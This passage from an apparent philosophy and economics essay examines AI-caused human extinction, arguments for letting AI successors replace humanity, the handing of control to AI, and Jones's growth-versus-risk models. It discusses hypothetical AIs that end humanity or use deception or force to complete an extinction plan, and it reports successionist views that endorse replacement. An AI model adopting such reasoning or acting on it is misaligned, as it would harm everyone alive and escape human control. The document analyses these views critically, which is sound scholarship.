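
Andreas Mogensen compares two lives, each with two periods. In the mild life, well-being is 1 in both periods. In the mixed life, it is 5 in one period and −1 in the other. Benatar grants that a life without suffering, like the mild one, is no worse than never existing. The mixed life seems better than the mild one, since its total well-being is 4 rather than 2. If never existing were better than the mixed life, it would also have to be better than the mild life, which Benatar denies. A life can therefore contain pain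 without being worse than never existing.

The mistake was to assume that something bad plus something neutral must add up to something bad. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, also accepts the asymmetry but denies that it makes never existing better.

Mogensen's reasoning applies to humanity as a whole. Nils Holtug had argued that if future happy lives count for nothing and miserable ones count against the future, extinction is better, because a few people will always be miserable. That inference contains the same mistake. Mogensen's argument does not prove that humanity's future would be good, and someone who thinks that no pleasure can make up for pain will not accept it. But that person has to deny that a runner can reasonably accept sore legs for the joy of a race.

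### Three views of extinction

Torres, a philosopher who has written a history of ideas about human extinction, separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it made people suffer or cut their lives short against their will. They disagree about the state that follows:

- On *equivalence views*, the state adds nothing, and extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about.
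- On *further-loss views*, the absence of humanity is an additional loss, and perhaps a far larger one.
- On *pro-extinctionist views*, a world without humans would be better than one with them.

Derek Parfit compared a disaster that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills 100%. With a population of 8.2 billion, the first would kill about 8.1 billion people and leave 82 million alive. On an equivalence view, killing the survivors too would add 82 million deaths, which is terrible but only about a hundredth of the total. Parfit thought that killing them would be much worse than all the earlier deaths, because it would also destroy humanity's future. Most pro-extinctionists would agree that each death makes the disaster worse, but they would consider the resulting absence of people an improvement.

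The three views give these verdicts on three ways an AI might bring about extinction:

| | Violent extinction | Instant, painless extinction | Voluntary childlessness after an AI persuades everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, because people suffer and lose their lives | Very bad if death harms the person who dies, otherwise not bad | Not bad, if the choice is free and causes no suffering |
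| Further-loss | Very bad, for the same reasons and because humanity has no future | Very bad, at least because humanity has no future | Still very bad, though perhaps less so |
| Pro-extinctionist | A very bad process that leads to a better state | Still unacceptable to most, because it kills people without their consent, but it leads to a better state | Good, or at least better than humanity continuing |

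Violently ending humanity would be wrong for the same reasons that killing one person is wrong, whatever one believes about humanity's future. Most pro-extinctionists agree, including the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose motto is "May we live long and die out". Torres finds only fringe exceptions. Torres also suggests that the process of extinction could cause a kind of suffering that ordinary disasters do not, because victims who knew that everyone was dying could not take comfort in the thought that life would go on.

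People who hold equivalence views disagree about instant, painless extinction. Epicurus thought that death does not harm the person who dies, because that person no longer exists to be harmed. On that view, nobody would be worse off if everyone died without warning or pain. The usual reply is that death harms people by depriving them of the life they would otherwise have had. The Epicurean view also has the uncomfortable implication that secretly killing a friendless person in their sleep does that person no harm. An Epicurean could still call it wrong to kill that person, or everyone, because an act can violate someone's rights without making them worse off.

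Further-loss views condemn even voluntary childlessness if it is universal. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing wrong with one person's celibacy but thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) explain in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that the most common argument for making the prevention of extinction a global priority is based on all the good lives that future people would otherwise live. Other arguments concern the loss of art and friendship, unfinished scientific work, or the loss of the only known beings who can act for moral reasons.

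The argument from future lives must overcome the widespread judgement that failing to create a happy person wrongs nobody. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, Roberts (2025) argues that Jeff McMahan leaves an essential claim unestablished at about this point in his account of why extinction seems the worst thing that could happen. Roberts suggests that McMahan may be relying on separate arguments against the asymmetry between happy and miserable lives.

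On an equivalence view, the verdict on the AI that persuades everyone depends on how it persuades them. Torres supposes that people who hold such views would not object if the AI used genuinely good arguments and coerced nobody. But a superintelligence might be able to convince people of a falsehood as easily as a truth, and they could not easily check its reasoning, so their agreement would be weak evidence that its argument was sound. Unanimous agreement is also unlikely. Metzinger expects humanity to declare war on such an AI immediately. If many people still wanted children, the AI could complete its plan only by force or deception, and extinction would no longer be voluntary.

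### Is a problem solved when nobody is left?

People object to disease because of what it does to patients, and a cure leaves the patients better off. Ending humanity would eliminate human disease without curing anyone, just as deaths among people on a hospital's waiting list shorten the list without anyone being treated. Popper's reason for giving priority to suffering leads to the same answer. He saw suffering as an appeal for help, and killing someone who is suffering doesn't help them unless they are asking to die.

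People can, however, prevent suffering even when no one is left to enjoy the result. Suppose a couple know that any child of theirs would inherit a painful, fatal disease, and decide not to have children. Most people would say they had prevented something bad. Benatar explains this by judging the absence of pain by the interests of the child who would have existed. Elizabeth Harman objects that the absence of pain is good only impersonally, not good for the child, because there is no child.

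Whoever is right, the couple's decision is not a model for dealing with existing patients, who usually want to go on living. It is a better model for ending humanity through childlessness. Even then, calling the problem solved assumes that suffering is all that matters, so the empty world can't be used as evidence for that assumption. People who hope that AI will end disease also want longer lives and time with their families, which extinction would not give them.

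### Does traditional utilitarianism escape the objection?

Many of the philosophers who raise the elimination argument against negative utilitarianism favour something closer to traditional utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximise total well-being, counting happiness and suffering equally. In *The World Destruction Argument* (*Inquiry*, 2019), Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism faces elimination arguments that are at least as strong.

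Suppose humanity's future would contain 100 units of happiness and 101 units of suffering. Its total value would be −1, and an empty future has a value of 0, so traditional utilitarianism also implies that it would be right to kill everyone painlessly if there were no better option. It could even justify killing everyone in a happy world, if the killer could replace them with slightly happier beings.

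A traditional utilitarian might answer that their theory calls for killing everyone in fewer situations than negative utilitarianism does. Knutsson replies that there is no clear way to count possible situations, and that only traditional utilitarianism would approve of some of these killings, such as replacing everyone with beings who had more suffering but even more happiness. A traditional utilitarian might also answer that killing everyone would never be the best option in real life. Negative utilitarians can say the same, because they have good reason to compromise with people who hold other values, and because wild animals would continue to suffer with nobody to help them if humans disappeared.

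Utilitarians of either kind can also say that a good person should develop a character that rules out mass killing. Knutsson points out that this does not change which act is right under their theory.

Knutsson's strongest argument for negative utilitarianism is that killing to prevent something worse is one of the least objectionable kinds of killing. The examples include putting down an injured animal and shooting someone who is about to commit murder. Killing people to create extra happiness does seem harder to justify. But the injured animal is killed for its own sake, and the would-be murderer is the source of the threat. Killing everyone would mean killing billions of people who want to live and threaten nobody.

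Opponents of negative utilitarianism can also grant Knutsson's comparison and reject the theory for other reasons, several of which appear in an earlier essay by Ord. Suppose that everyone would gladly accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness, with both measured by how much they affect a person's well-being. Everyone would be better off by 5 units. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness, however, the exchange scores 10 − 15 = −5, and weak negative utilitarianism forbids it. Traditional utilitarianism permits the exchange, which gives it an advantage unrelated to killing.

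Knutsson avoids this problem by denying that happiness has any positive value, and reports never having noticed an experience that was better than neutral. Knutsson remembers even major accomplishments mainly as relief. Ord calls it crazy to say that happiness contributes nothing to well-being. Knutsson concedes that the dispute may come down to fundamental judgements on which there is little more to say. In a separate reply, Knutsson (2016) complains that Ord's essay makes strong claims without pointing readers to published work that challenges them.

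Johan Gustafsson later took up the comparison in a 2022 draft. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* says the draft grants that many common objections apply to both theories and offers new ones meant to apply only to the negative form. The reply argues that the other theory faces counterparts to these new objections, and that the counterparts are worse.

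Even if Knutsson is right, this shows at most that negative utilitarianism does no worse than its rival on this point. Under both theories, whether killing everyone is right depends on a total. Anyone confident that it would be wrong can reject both theories and hold that people have rights that a better total does not override.

### Fates worse than extinction

That confidence is hardest to maintain when considering futures worse than extinction. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) starts from the common belief that some fates are worse than death. It cites a survey of hospital patients with severe illnesses, most of whom considered it worse than death to be incontinent, to rely on a feeding tube or to be unable to get out of bed. Some people choose euthanasia where the law allows it. A civilisation might also face a fate worse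 than death if most people survived but suffered enormously.

In a simple version of the comparison, a mainly happy life counts as +1, a mainly unhappy life as −1, and never existing as 0. If six billion people lived unhappy lives and two billion lived happy ones, the total would be −4 billion, which is worse than an empty world. Sotala and Gloor call this a "net suffering outcome". A traditional utilitarian could accept a temporary one if it was needed to bring about much more happiness later. In a "pan-generational" net suffering outcome, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones across all the people who will ever live. A traditional utilitarian who was certain of such a future would have to prefer extinction. Someone who normally regards extinction as a further loss might also prefer it, since that future would contain little good to lose.

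Even a mostly happy future might be worse than extinction if some suffering is too terrible for happiness to outweigh. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives this possibility from premises that many people would accept. One is that enough lives of torture are worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living. Another is that enough of these slightly bad lives can outweigh any number of good ones. Together with a few assumptions about rankings (for example, that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), these premises imply that no number of happy lives can make up for one life of sufficiently severe torture. Somebody will almost certainly live such a life, so it would seem better if nobody were born again.

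Mogensen does not endorse this conclusion, and considers its apparent support for extinction its greatest drawback. Suffering that nothing can outweigh might be so extreme that nobody will ever experience it over a whole life. Ranking outcomes also doesn't settle what anyone should do, because there may be strong reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on how well people's lives go.

The comparison with individual patients also has limits. Sotala and Gloor note that the patients in the survey were judging conditions they might face in the future, and people often adapt to misfortunes better than they expect. Voluntary euthanasia is also easier to defend than ending humanity because the person who will die makes the choice. In a miserable world, some people would still want to live, and it's hard to see who could have the right to choose death for them.

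Still, if everyone were in unbearable pain, no relief could ever come, and all of them asked to die, it would be hard to insist that humanity must go on. The usual judgment against extinction probably has to allow for that exception. But the exception does little to justify extinction by Metzinger's AI, because a superintelligence that could end everyone's suffering by ending their lives could probably relieve much of it in other ways. Extinction would be a last resort only if those ways failed.

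Ending humanity would not necessarily end suffering either. Sotala and Gloor warn that a superintelligence indifferent to suffering might create vast numbers of minds that feel pain, either as workers or inside simulations. An AI that replaced humanity could therefore cause far more suffering than it ended. They recommend looking for measures that reduce the risk of either extinction or enormous suffering without raising the risk of the other, because people with very different values could support such measures.

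## Whether replacement by artificial minds could be acceptable

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for sufficiently worthy AI to replace humanity. Artificial minds might live in a world without humans, and they might be happier, kinder and more accomplished than people have ever been. Unlike negative utilitarians, successionists can value happiness as highly as anyone. They reason that if well-being or achievement makes a future good, beings with more of it would make a better future, whether they are made of neurons or silicon.

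The roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote the 1988 book *Mind Children*, pictured humanity's artificial successors as its offspring. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) quotes him calling future machines our progeny and "ourselves in more potent form". Richard Sutton, who won computer science's Turing Award in 2025, makes the same comparison. *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Slashdot's digest of a newspaper article, reports that he asked whether parents would want a button that turned off a misbehaving child. Sutton saw nothing "sacred about human DNA" when he was asked about AIs wiping out humanity.

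The comparison between artificial minds and children has limits. Parents accept that their children will outlive them and take over their affairs, but not that their children may kill them. One family's children also don't normally prevent other families from having any.

### Shiller's argument

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller, 2017) makes a more careful case, based on two assumptions about technology. The first is that people will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the ability to fall in love. The second is that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, prejudice and bodies that wear out.

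The moral premise, the "Future Beneficence Principle", is that we should make a fairly small sacrifice if it would make later generations much better off, even though different individuals will then exist. Shiller argues for it from a more widely accepted principle, that we shouldn't enrich ourselves when doing so harms future generations far more than it benefits us.

If a country keeps burning coal for profit, its energy policy will affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two it will have changed who exists. People in the hotter world can't say that a cleaner policy would have made them better off, because under that policy they would never have lived. If burning the coal is still wrong, the reason must be that it brings about a world with less well-being when a better one was available. Shiller sees no good way to accept this as a reason for avoiding worse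 futures but reject it as a reason for choosing better ones.

Land, energy and raw materials are limited, and artificial creatures might use them to live better lives than humans can. Shiller concludes that once this is possible, we should engineer the extinction of the human race and devote the resources to these creatures.

Shiller rules out using the argument for replacement to justify force against people's wishes. Nobody would have to commit suicide, because each generation could be much smaller than the one before. The last humans would have their artificial progeny for company, and people might keep a right to have natural children. Shiller calls replacement "the good and decent thing" to do, but leaves open whether humanity would do anything wrong by carrying on.

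One objection to replacement is that struggle and imperfection may give human lives their depth. Shiller replies that designers could include whatever limitations make a life better, and that evolution is unlikely to have produced exactly the right amount of misery. Shiller also argues that improving humans instead would mean repairing bodies that weren't designed to be easy to repair, and that improved humans would still need farmland. On the loss of diversity, Shiller answers that artificial creatures could differ from one another far more than people do, and that a few small human communities could be kept to add to that diversity. Keeping those communities is a larger concession than Shiller suggests, because humans would not be extinct if a few thousand survived.

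Shiller also assumes that replacement "will not harm us too much". For many people, giving up children and grandchildren would be one of the greatest sacrifices of their lives. Shiller could reply that a few generations would make this sacrifice and every later generation would benefit.

The assumption that human vices would be easy to leave out is harder to defend. Developers train a system and then try to find out what it has learned, as with the agent that ran to the coin's old position, rather than choosing its traits directly. Shiller invites readers who reject the conclusion to treat the argument as a reason to doubt one of its assumptions, and the one about vices seems the best candidate.

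### The replacement argument in numbers

Traditional utilitarianism leads to replacement more directly. Suppose that the Earth's resources could support either ten billion human lives, each containing 10 units of well-being, or twenty billion artificial lives, each containing 11 units. The totals are:

- humans: 10 billion × 10 = 100 billion units
- artificial minds: 20 billion × 11 = 220 billion units

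Replacement adds 120 billion units, so someone who wants the greatest total should choose it. Torbjörn Tännsjö, a Swedish utilitarian, holds that humans should let happier beings replace them.

Most of the gain in this example comes from doubling the population, which adds 100 billion units. The one extra unit in each artificial life adds the other 20 billion. Replacement would still raise the total, to 120 billion, if the artificial minds had only 6 units each, although each would be worse off than a human. A utilitarian who cared about the average would reject that exchange but accept the original one, since 11 is more than 10.

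The same calculation can also justify killing. Suppose ten billion people are alive, each with 5 units of well-being still to come. Killing them all would lose 50 billion units, reducing the net gain from replacement from 120 billion to 70 billion. The gain would remain 120 billion if they instead lived out their lives and had no children. The theory therefore implies that a gentle succession is better where possible, but that a massacre would be right if it were the only way to get the artificial population. Knutsson used the same implication against traditional utilitarianism.

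Critics can reject the premise that creating happy beings makes up for losses to people who already exist. On a person-affecting view, nobody has a reason to create the twenty billion artificial lives, because no one misses out if they never exist. But that view also removes one of the main reasons for wanting humanity to continue, because the lives of possible great-grandchildren wouldn't count either.

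Other critics accept the totals but hold that people have a right not to be killed, which 120 billion units of well-being don't override. That right rules out the massacre but not voluntary replacement. To call voluntary replacement bad as well, a critic has to claim that humanity has some value that a sum of well-being leaves out.

### The "worthy successor"

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, has done more than most to promote succession as a practical aim. In *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, Sutner quotes Faggella's definition of a worthy successor, which would surpass the whole human race in intelligence, capability, ability to survive and "(subsequently)" moral value. Faggella thinks humanity will probably fade out fairly soon after AGI arrives and that people won't have much control over this, though they might arrange "a nice way of bowing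 out".

The word "subsequently" in the definition leaves a gap, because lasting longer doesn't give a species more moral value. Horseshoe crabs have survived far longer than people have, and nobody ranks them above us for that reason. If a brilliant system could devote itself to counting grains of sand, intelligence doesn't confer moral value either. According to *Superhuman Moral Standing*, by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, most philosophers hold that nothing matters more than a human being. That view could be wrong, but successionists need an argument against it.

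Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a stronger case that Faggella made at an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. He said that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity carries it like a torch. AI, he argued, might carry it much further and have experiences of bliss that people can't imagine. In this argument, the successors' value comes from what they would feel rather than from their power.

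Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the symposium that AI should be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist hoped that humans would merge with AI, though only a select group would make the transition, while a researcher at a major AI company was content for humans not to survive, believing that the human spirit would live on in AIs, which had learned from human writing.

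If AI outlasted humanity, its preservation of human writing would be a weak consolation, because something can preserve writing without being able to enjoy it, as a library does.

Vox reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, along with members of think tanks that influence American AI policy. It says the view isn't a fringe one, though attending shows interest and not necessarily agreement. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who thinks that few people hold such beliefs but that these people occupy "stations of great influence". It also describes a 2015 party at which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution.

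Elon Musk argued with Page about this at the time, but may have softened since. In an October 2026 post, which Torres (2026) reproduces in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software. Many readers took the post as an endorsement of replacement, though Musk didn't say in it what should happen to humans afterwards.

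### Who counts as humanity

Whether succession would count as human extinction depends on the definition. Sienicki and Sienicki define extinction as the death of the last *Homo sapiens*, so humanity would be extinct even if contented machines filled the planet. Bostrom has defined existential risk as a threat to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include machines. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants with moral status at least comparable to ours, even non-biological ones.

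Suppose that AIs killed everyone and then built a happy civilisation. If those AIs count as our descendants, humanity would have survived in Greaves and MacAskill's sense, even though every human had been killed. If the AIs were intelligent but felt nothing, they would presumably lack the required moral status, and humanity would be extinct in that sense. They might still count as intelligent life in Bostrom's sense, but his definition of existential catastrophe also covers the permanent loss of the potential for desirable development, so the outcome could still qualify.

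These definitions help philosophers discuss a distant future in which people may have changed beyond recognition, but they don't make killing people's children any less wrong. They also make a promise to "safeguard humanity's future" easy to misunderstand, since most people who hear it will think of their own children and grandchildren.

The successors' origin may matter too. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) distinguishes AIs that people build from scratch from "posthumans", who would be transformed versions of people, perhaps with their minds uploaded to computers. Torres thinks that journalists who write only about the first group miss a larger movement in Silicon Valley whose members want to become the successors themselves. People who uploaded their minds would survive only if the upload is the same person and not just a copy.

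People could also value artificial successors without wanting to disappear. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that creating such beings could give our own lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would continue after ours. This might comfort people who were dying out for other reasons, but it supports creating offspring just as well if humans remain. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher whom Faggella interviewed in *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, imagines the successor as a whole civilisation, which could include people.

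### Would the successors have what makes life valuable?

If the artificial minds in the example aren't conscious, their twenty billion lives contain no well-being. If *p* is the probability that they are conscious, their expected total is 220 × *p* billion units, which exceeds the human total of 100 billion only if *p* is above about 45%. With equal populations of ten billion, *p* would have to exceed 91%.

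Larger artificial populations lower the threshold. With twenty trillion artificial minds instead of twenty billion, a chance of about one in 2,200 that they were conscious would be enough. Someone who maximised the expected total would then replace humanity, even though doing so would almost certainly put a permanent end to all experience originating from Earth. Most people would treat that as a reason to distrust the calculation.

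Shiller grants that it is very reasonable to doubt whether we could ever know that artificial minds were conscious. But he argues that this doubt doesn't affect the moral question, and that anyone who relies on it might have to reconsider once scientists understand consciousness better. This is a fair reply to anyone who opposes replacement in all circumstances. In practice, the doubt still favours waiting, because people can carry out a postponed replacement later but can't undo their replacement by unconscious machines.

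Talking with the machines may not resolve the doubt either, because a system that has learned from human writing can describe joy or pain fluently whether or not it feels any. Kulveit notes that some versions of ChatGPT have already persuaded users to campaign for AI rights, and warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy.

Even conscious successors might lack much of what people value. The blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Should The Future Be Human?* raises the question of whether they would be individuals. Millions of copies of one model might work together more like a hive mind than a nation. It also isn't obvious that twenty billion copies with nearly identical experiences would have twenty billion times the value of one. Alexander adds that almost any goal, even making paperclips, would lead an AI to study physics, but that other pursuits, such as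 art, might not arise in the same way.

Successionists can reply that they want only a worthy successor and would reject one like this. Kulveit thinks they often switch between the claim that some form of succession might someday be desirable and the claim that the forms likely to happen if nobody prevents them would be good. Shiller defends a version of the first claim. Companies racing to build more capable systems would need the second, which a philosophical case for ideal successors doesn't support.

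### Fading out and being pushed out

Kulveit objects that most people want their children to inherit the future, so succession would in practice require force or trickery. Shiller avoids the objection by making the process voluntary. But a voluntary process would probably not end in extinction. Suppose that 90% of today's 8.2 billion people chose to have no children, and the other 10% had just enough to replace themselves. The population would fall to about 820 million and stay there. Extinction would require somebody to put pressure on the people who had refused.

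This gives a successionist who takes consent seriously a reason to settle for coexistence. Torres considers coexistence implausible because superior beings would see humans as useless consumers of resources and have no reason to keep them. Torres may be right about some successors, but beings that starved people to take their land would be killing them, which counts heavily against calling those beings worthy.

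Humanity might die out because AIs outbid people for land and energy until few families could afford children. Nobody would kill anyone, and every transaction might be legal, but people would not have meaningfully chosen to die out.

People could also survive but give up control, an outcome known as "handover". In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) distinguishes it from successionism, which she thinks is uncommon, and reports that many people in San Francisco's AI world see rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) defends giving AIs most high-stakes decisions once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the idea in late November 2026. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) doubts that Amodei meant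 it, citing his earlier writing and statements by other Anthropic leaders.

A handover to artificial minds kills nobody, so the objections to mass killing don't apply to it. It could still be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent and went badly. The people who agreed to it would also be deciding for descendants who could never reverse the decision.

### May people prefer their own kind?

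Even if artificial successors were conscious, happy and good, many people would still prefer humans. A Vox reporter defends this preference by arguing that value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us". But artificial minds could make the same argument about themselves.

Shiller compares attachment to our species with biases in favour of one's own race or sex. But racists wrong people who already exist and have claims on others, whereas declining to create a population of artificial minds wrongs none of them, because they don't exist. Similarly, parents may devote themselves to their own children without believing they are the best in the world, but may not injure the neighbours' children to benefit their own.

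Partiality toward humanity is a good reason not to build our replacements, but it would be a much weaker excuse for mistreating artificial minds that already existed and could suffer.

### Why the view spreads

Kulveit asks why people would find successionism attractive, leaving aside the arguments for it. People who build AI often know the case that it could be catastrophic, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Others grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, dread extinction, want to be on the winning side, or have learned to expect that technology makes life better. Such conflicts are uncomfortable, and ideas that relieve the discomfort tend to spread whether or not they are true. Successionism relieves it by presenting AI as humanity's rightful heir, which lets AI's builders see themselves as heroes and lets people see a frightening outcome as a happy one.

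On this account, successionism recombines ideas that were already popular. Disgust at human cruelty makes our replacement seem less tragic. The fight against racism suggests that a preference for humans is one more prejudice. The idea that history moves in an inevitable direction makes resistance look pointless. Chatbots may make successionism more appealing, because those that claim to be conscious can win sympathy and so gain more users.

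The explanation is plausible, but Kulveit supports it with quotations rather than measurements. If it is right, successionism should be most common among people close to AI development, and the gatherings in New York and San Francisco fit that pattern. But people who already like the idea of artificial successors may be more likely to go into AI. Kulveit also acknowledges that there are easier ways to relieve the same discomfort, such as believing that the risk is low or that it's better for responsible people to build AI first.

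None of this shows that successionism is false. Kulveit believes it is and argues for this separately, partly on the ground that replacing humanity might destroy things of value that nobody yet understands. Shiller explains resistance to replacement as the natural reaction of "creatures attached to their own existence". Each side can explain why the other holds its beliefs without showing that those beliefs are false. Both a builder's wish to be a hero and a reader's wish to go on living are reasons to check the argument for succession more carefully.

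## Economic models of growth against extinction risk

People who want AI's benefits for themselves and their children, rather than for artificial successors, still have to decide how much danger to accept in return. To study this choice, economists imagine a "social planner", a single decision-maker who adds up everyone's well-being and chooses for the whole world. The exercise shows which assumptions favor taking more risk or less.

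### How long to run a dangerous technology

Jones begins with a very simple model. Using advanced AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate *g*, but each year of use also carries a probability δ of human extinction. The planner chooses the number of years, *T*. To keep the mathematics easy, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and any survivors then consume the same amount for ever. They consume *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*), where *c*₀ is consumption today, and the probability that anyone survives is e^(−δ*T*). If *u*(*c*) is the utility, or well-being, that a person gets from a year of consuming *c*, and death counts as zero, the planner maximises

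e^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*))

Population size and the weight on future years multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect the best *T*. One more year of use costs δ × *u*(*c*), the chance of losing everything times what there is to lose. It gains *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the utility of one extra unit of consumption. The planner should stop when the two are equal, which happens when

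*u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*) = *g* / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. The right side stays fixed, so the planner runs the AI until the value of a year of life reaches *g*/δ.

Jones starts with the value of a statistical life, the sum a government or population will pay to prevent one expected death. The American figure is roughly $10 million, which is the total if 100,000 people each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying. Spread over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left, that is $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

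Jones then supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, at an extinction risk of 1% a year. Since *g*/δ is 10, the AI should run until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six. How long that takes depends on utility curvature (γ), which is how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

With γ = 1, called log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If today's consumption counts as 1, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln *c*. It reaches 10 when ln *c* is 4, or when people consume 55 times as much as today. At 10% growth this takes 40 years. The chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction.

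With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c* and the value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1. This value reaches 10 after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by only 57%, and the planner accepts a 4% chance of extinction. With γ = 3, the AI runs for 2.4 years, with a total extinction risk of 2%.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on under any of the three curvatures, whereas at 1% a planner with log utility would run it for 40 years. The decision changes at a yearly risk of about 1.7% (10% divided by 6). Jones says openly that he made up both the 1% and the 2%, and nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to tell them apart. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that such work also assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people.

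Jones notes that poorer people would accept more risk. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times a year's consumption. At a yearly extinction risk of 2%, which the average American would refuse, this person would want to run the AI for more than five years, accepting a total risk of about 10%. Most of the world's people consume less than the average American, so a planner calibrated to American incomes may be more cautious than most people would be.

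### Why infinite wealth is worth so little risk

When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling. In the γ = 2 example, utility is 7 − 1/*c*, so it is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Even infinite consumption would improve each year of life by only a sixth. If the alternative were today's standard of living forever, the planner would accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, since 6/7 of 7 is 6. People would also get richer without AI, so the acceptable risk is lower still.

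Jones's second model allows for this. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. The planner either adopts AI permanently, with a one-time risk of extinction, or never does. The risk cutoff, the highest probability of extinction at which the model still recommends using the AI, is

1 − (value of the future without AI) / (value of the future with AI)

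When γ = 2, utility in Jones's model is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption. Jones discounts later years at a net 2%, which combines impatience, births and deaths, so the constant 7 contributes 7/0.02 = 350 to the value of the future. The 1/*c* term shrinks as people get richer. It subtracts 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25 at ordinary 2% growth and 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3 at 10% growth. The future is therefore worth 325 without AI and 341.7 with it, and the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Infinite consumption would eliminate the 1/*c* term but raise the cutoff only to 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%.

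| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper bound, and the planner would accept any extinction risk below 100% in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and economists have mostly preferred values of γ above 1.

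The low cutoffs in the bottom two rows depend on the ceiling staying fixed. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, reports an objection from the economist Philip Trammell that new products may raise the ceiling. For example, a billionaire in 1900 couldn't buy antibiotics. If AI's inventions raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, infinite consumption would be worth 8/0.02 = 400, and the cutoff would rise from 7.1% to 19%. Jones's result is therefore best read as a claim about having more of what people can already buy.

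### Longer lives, "in the same units"

The cutoffs rise sharply when AI also halves mortality, doubling life expectancy to 200 years. For γ = 2, the net discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, the future with AI is worth 458, and the cutoff is 1 − 325/458, or 29%.

Jones explains that mortality gains are "in the same units" as existential risk. In the model, extra money has diminishing utility, so the second million adds much less than the first, but extra years of life don't lose value this way. In the simple version with a yearly extinction risk, a person's chance of being alive depends only on the sum of that risk and the ordinary death rate. Cutting ordinary deaths by half a percentage point a year therefore offsets half a point of yearly extinction risk.

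Longer life accounts for most of these high cutoffs. If consumption is left out altogether, the cutoff is

1 − (*r* + 0.5%) / (*r* + 1%)

where *r* is the planner's discount rate minus the birth rate. Jones sets *r* at 1%, which gives 25%, close to all the figures for halved mortality at γ = 2 and 3.

In the same formula, a planner who cares more about the future has a lower *r*. Jones tries −0.45%. If AI brings infinite wealth but no longer lives, the cutoff for γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. It would approach zero as *r* fell further, because extinction would destroy more and more future generations in exchange for a limited gain. If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises from 30% to 91%, because all those generations would live longer too. Concern for the distant future can therefore lead the planner to extreme caution or extreme recklessness, depending on whether AI lengthens lives.

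The 91% should not be taken too seriously. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and much of the benefit comes from the extra people. To show that this doesn't matter, he gives another example in which the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long. Without discounting, the planner in that example accepts a risk of up to 50%. That is still a huge risk, but it is far enough below 91% that the assumption about births does matter. Bostrom's timing models avoid this problem because they count only people alive now.

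### A tenth of the people, or a tenth of a chance

Trading ordinary deaths against extinction assumes that both kinds of death are equally bad. Jones acknowledges that the planner in his model treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person faces a 10% chance of dying either way. He adds that many people feel the two are different, and that respecting this feeling could lower the cutoffs.

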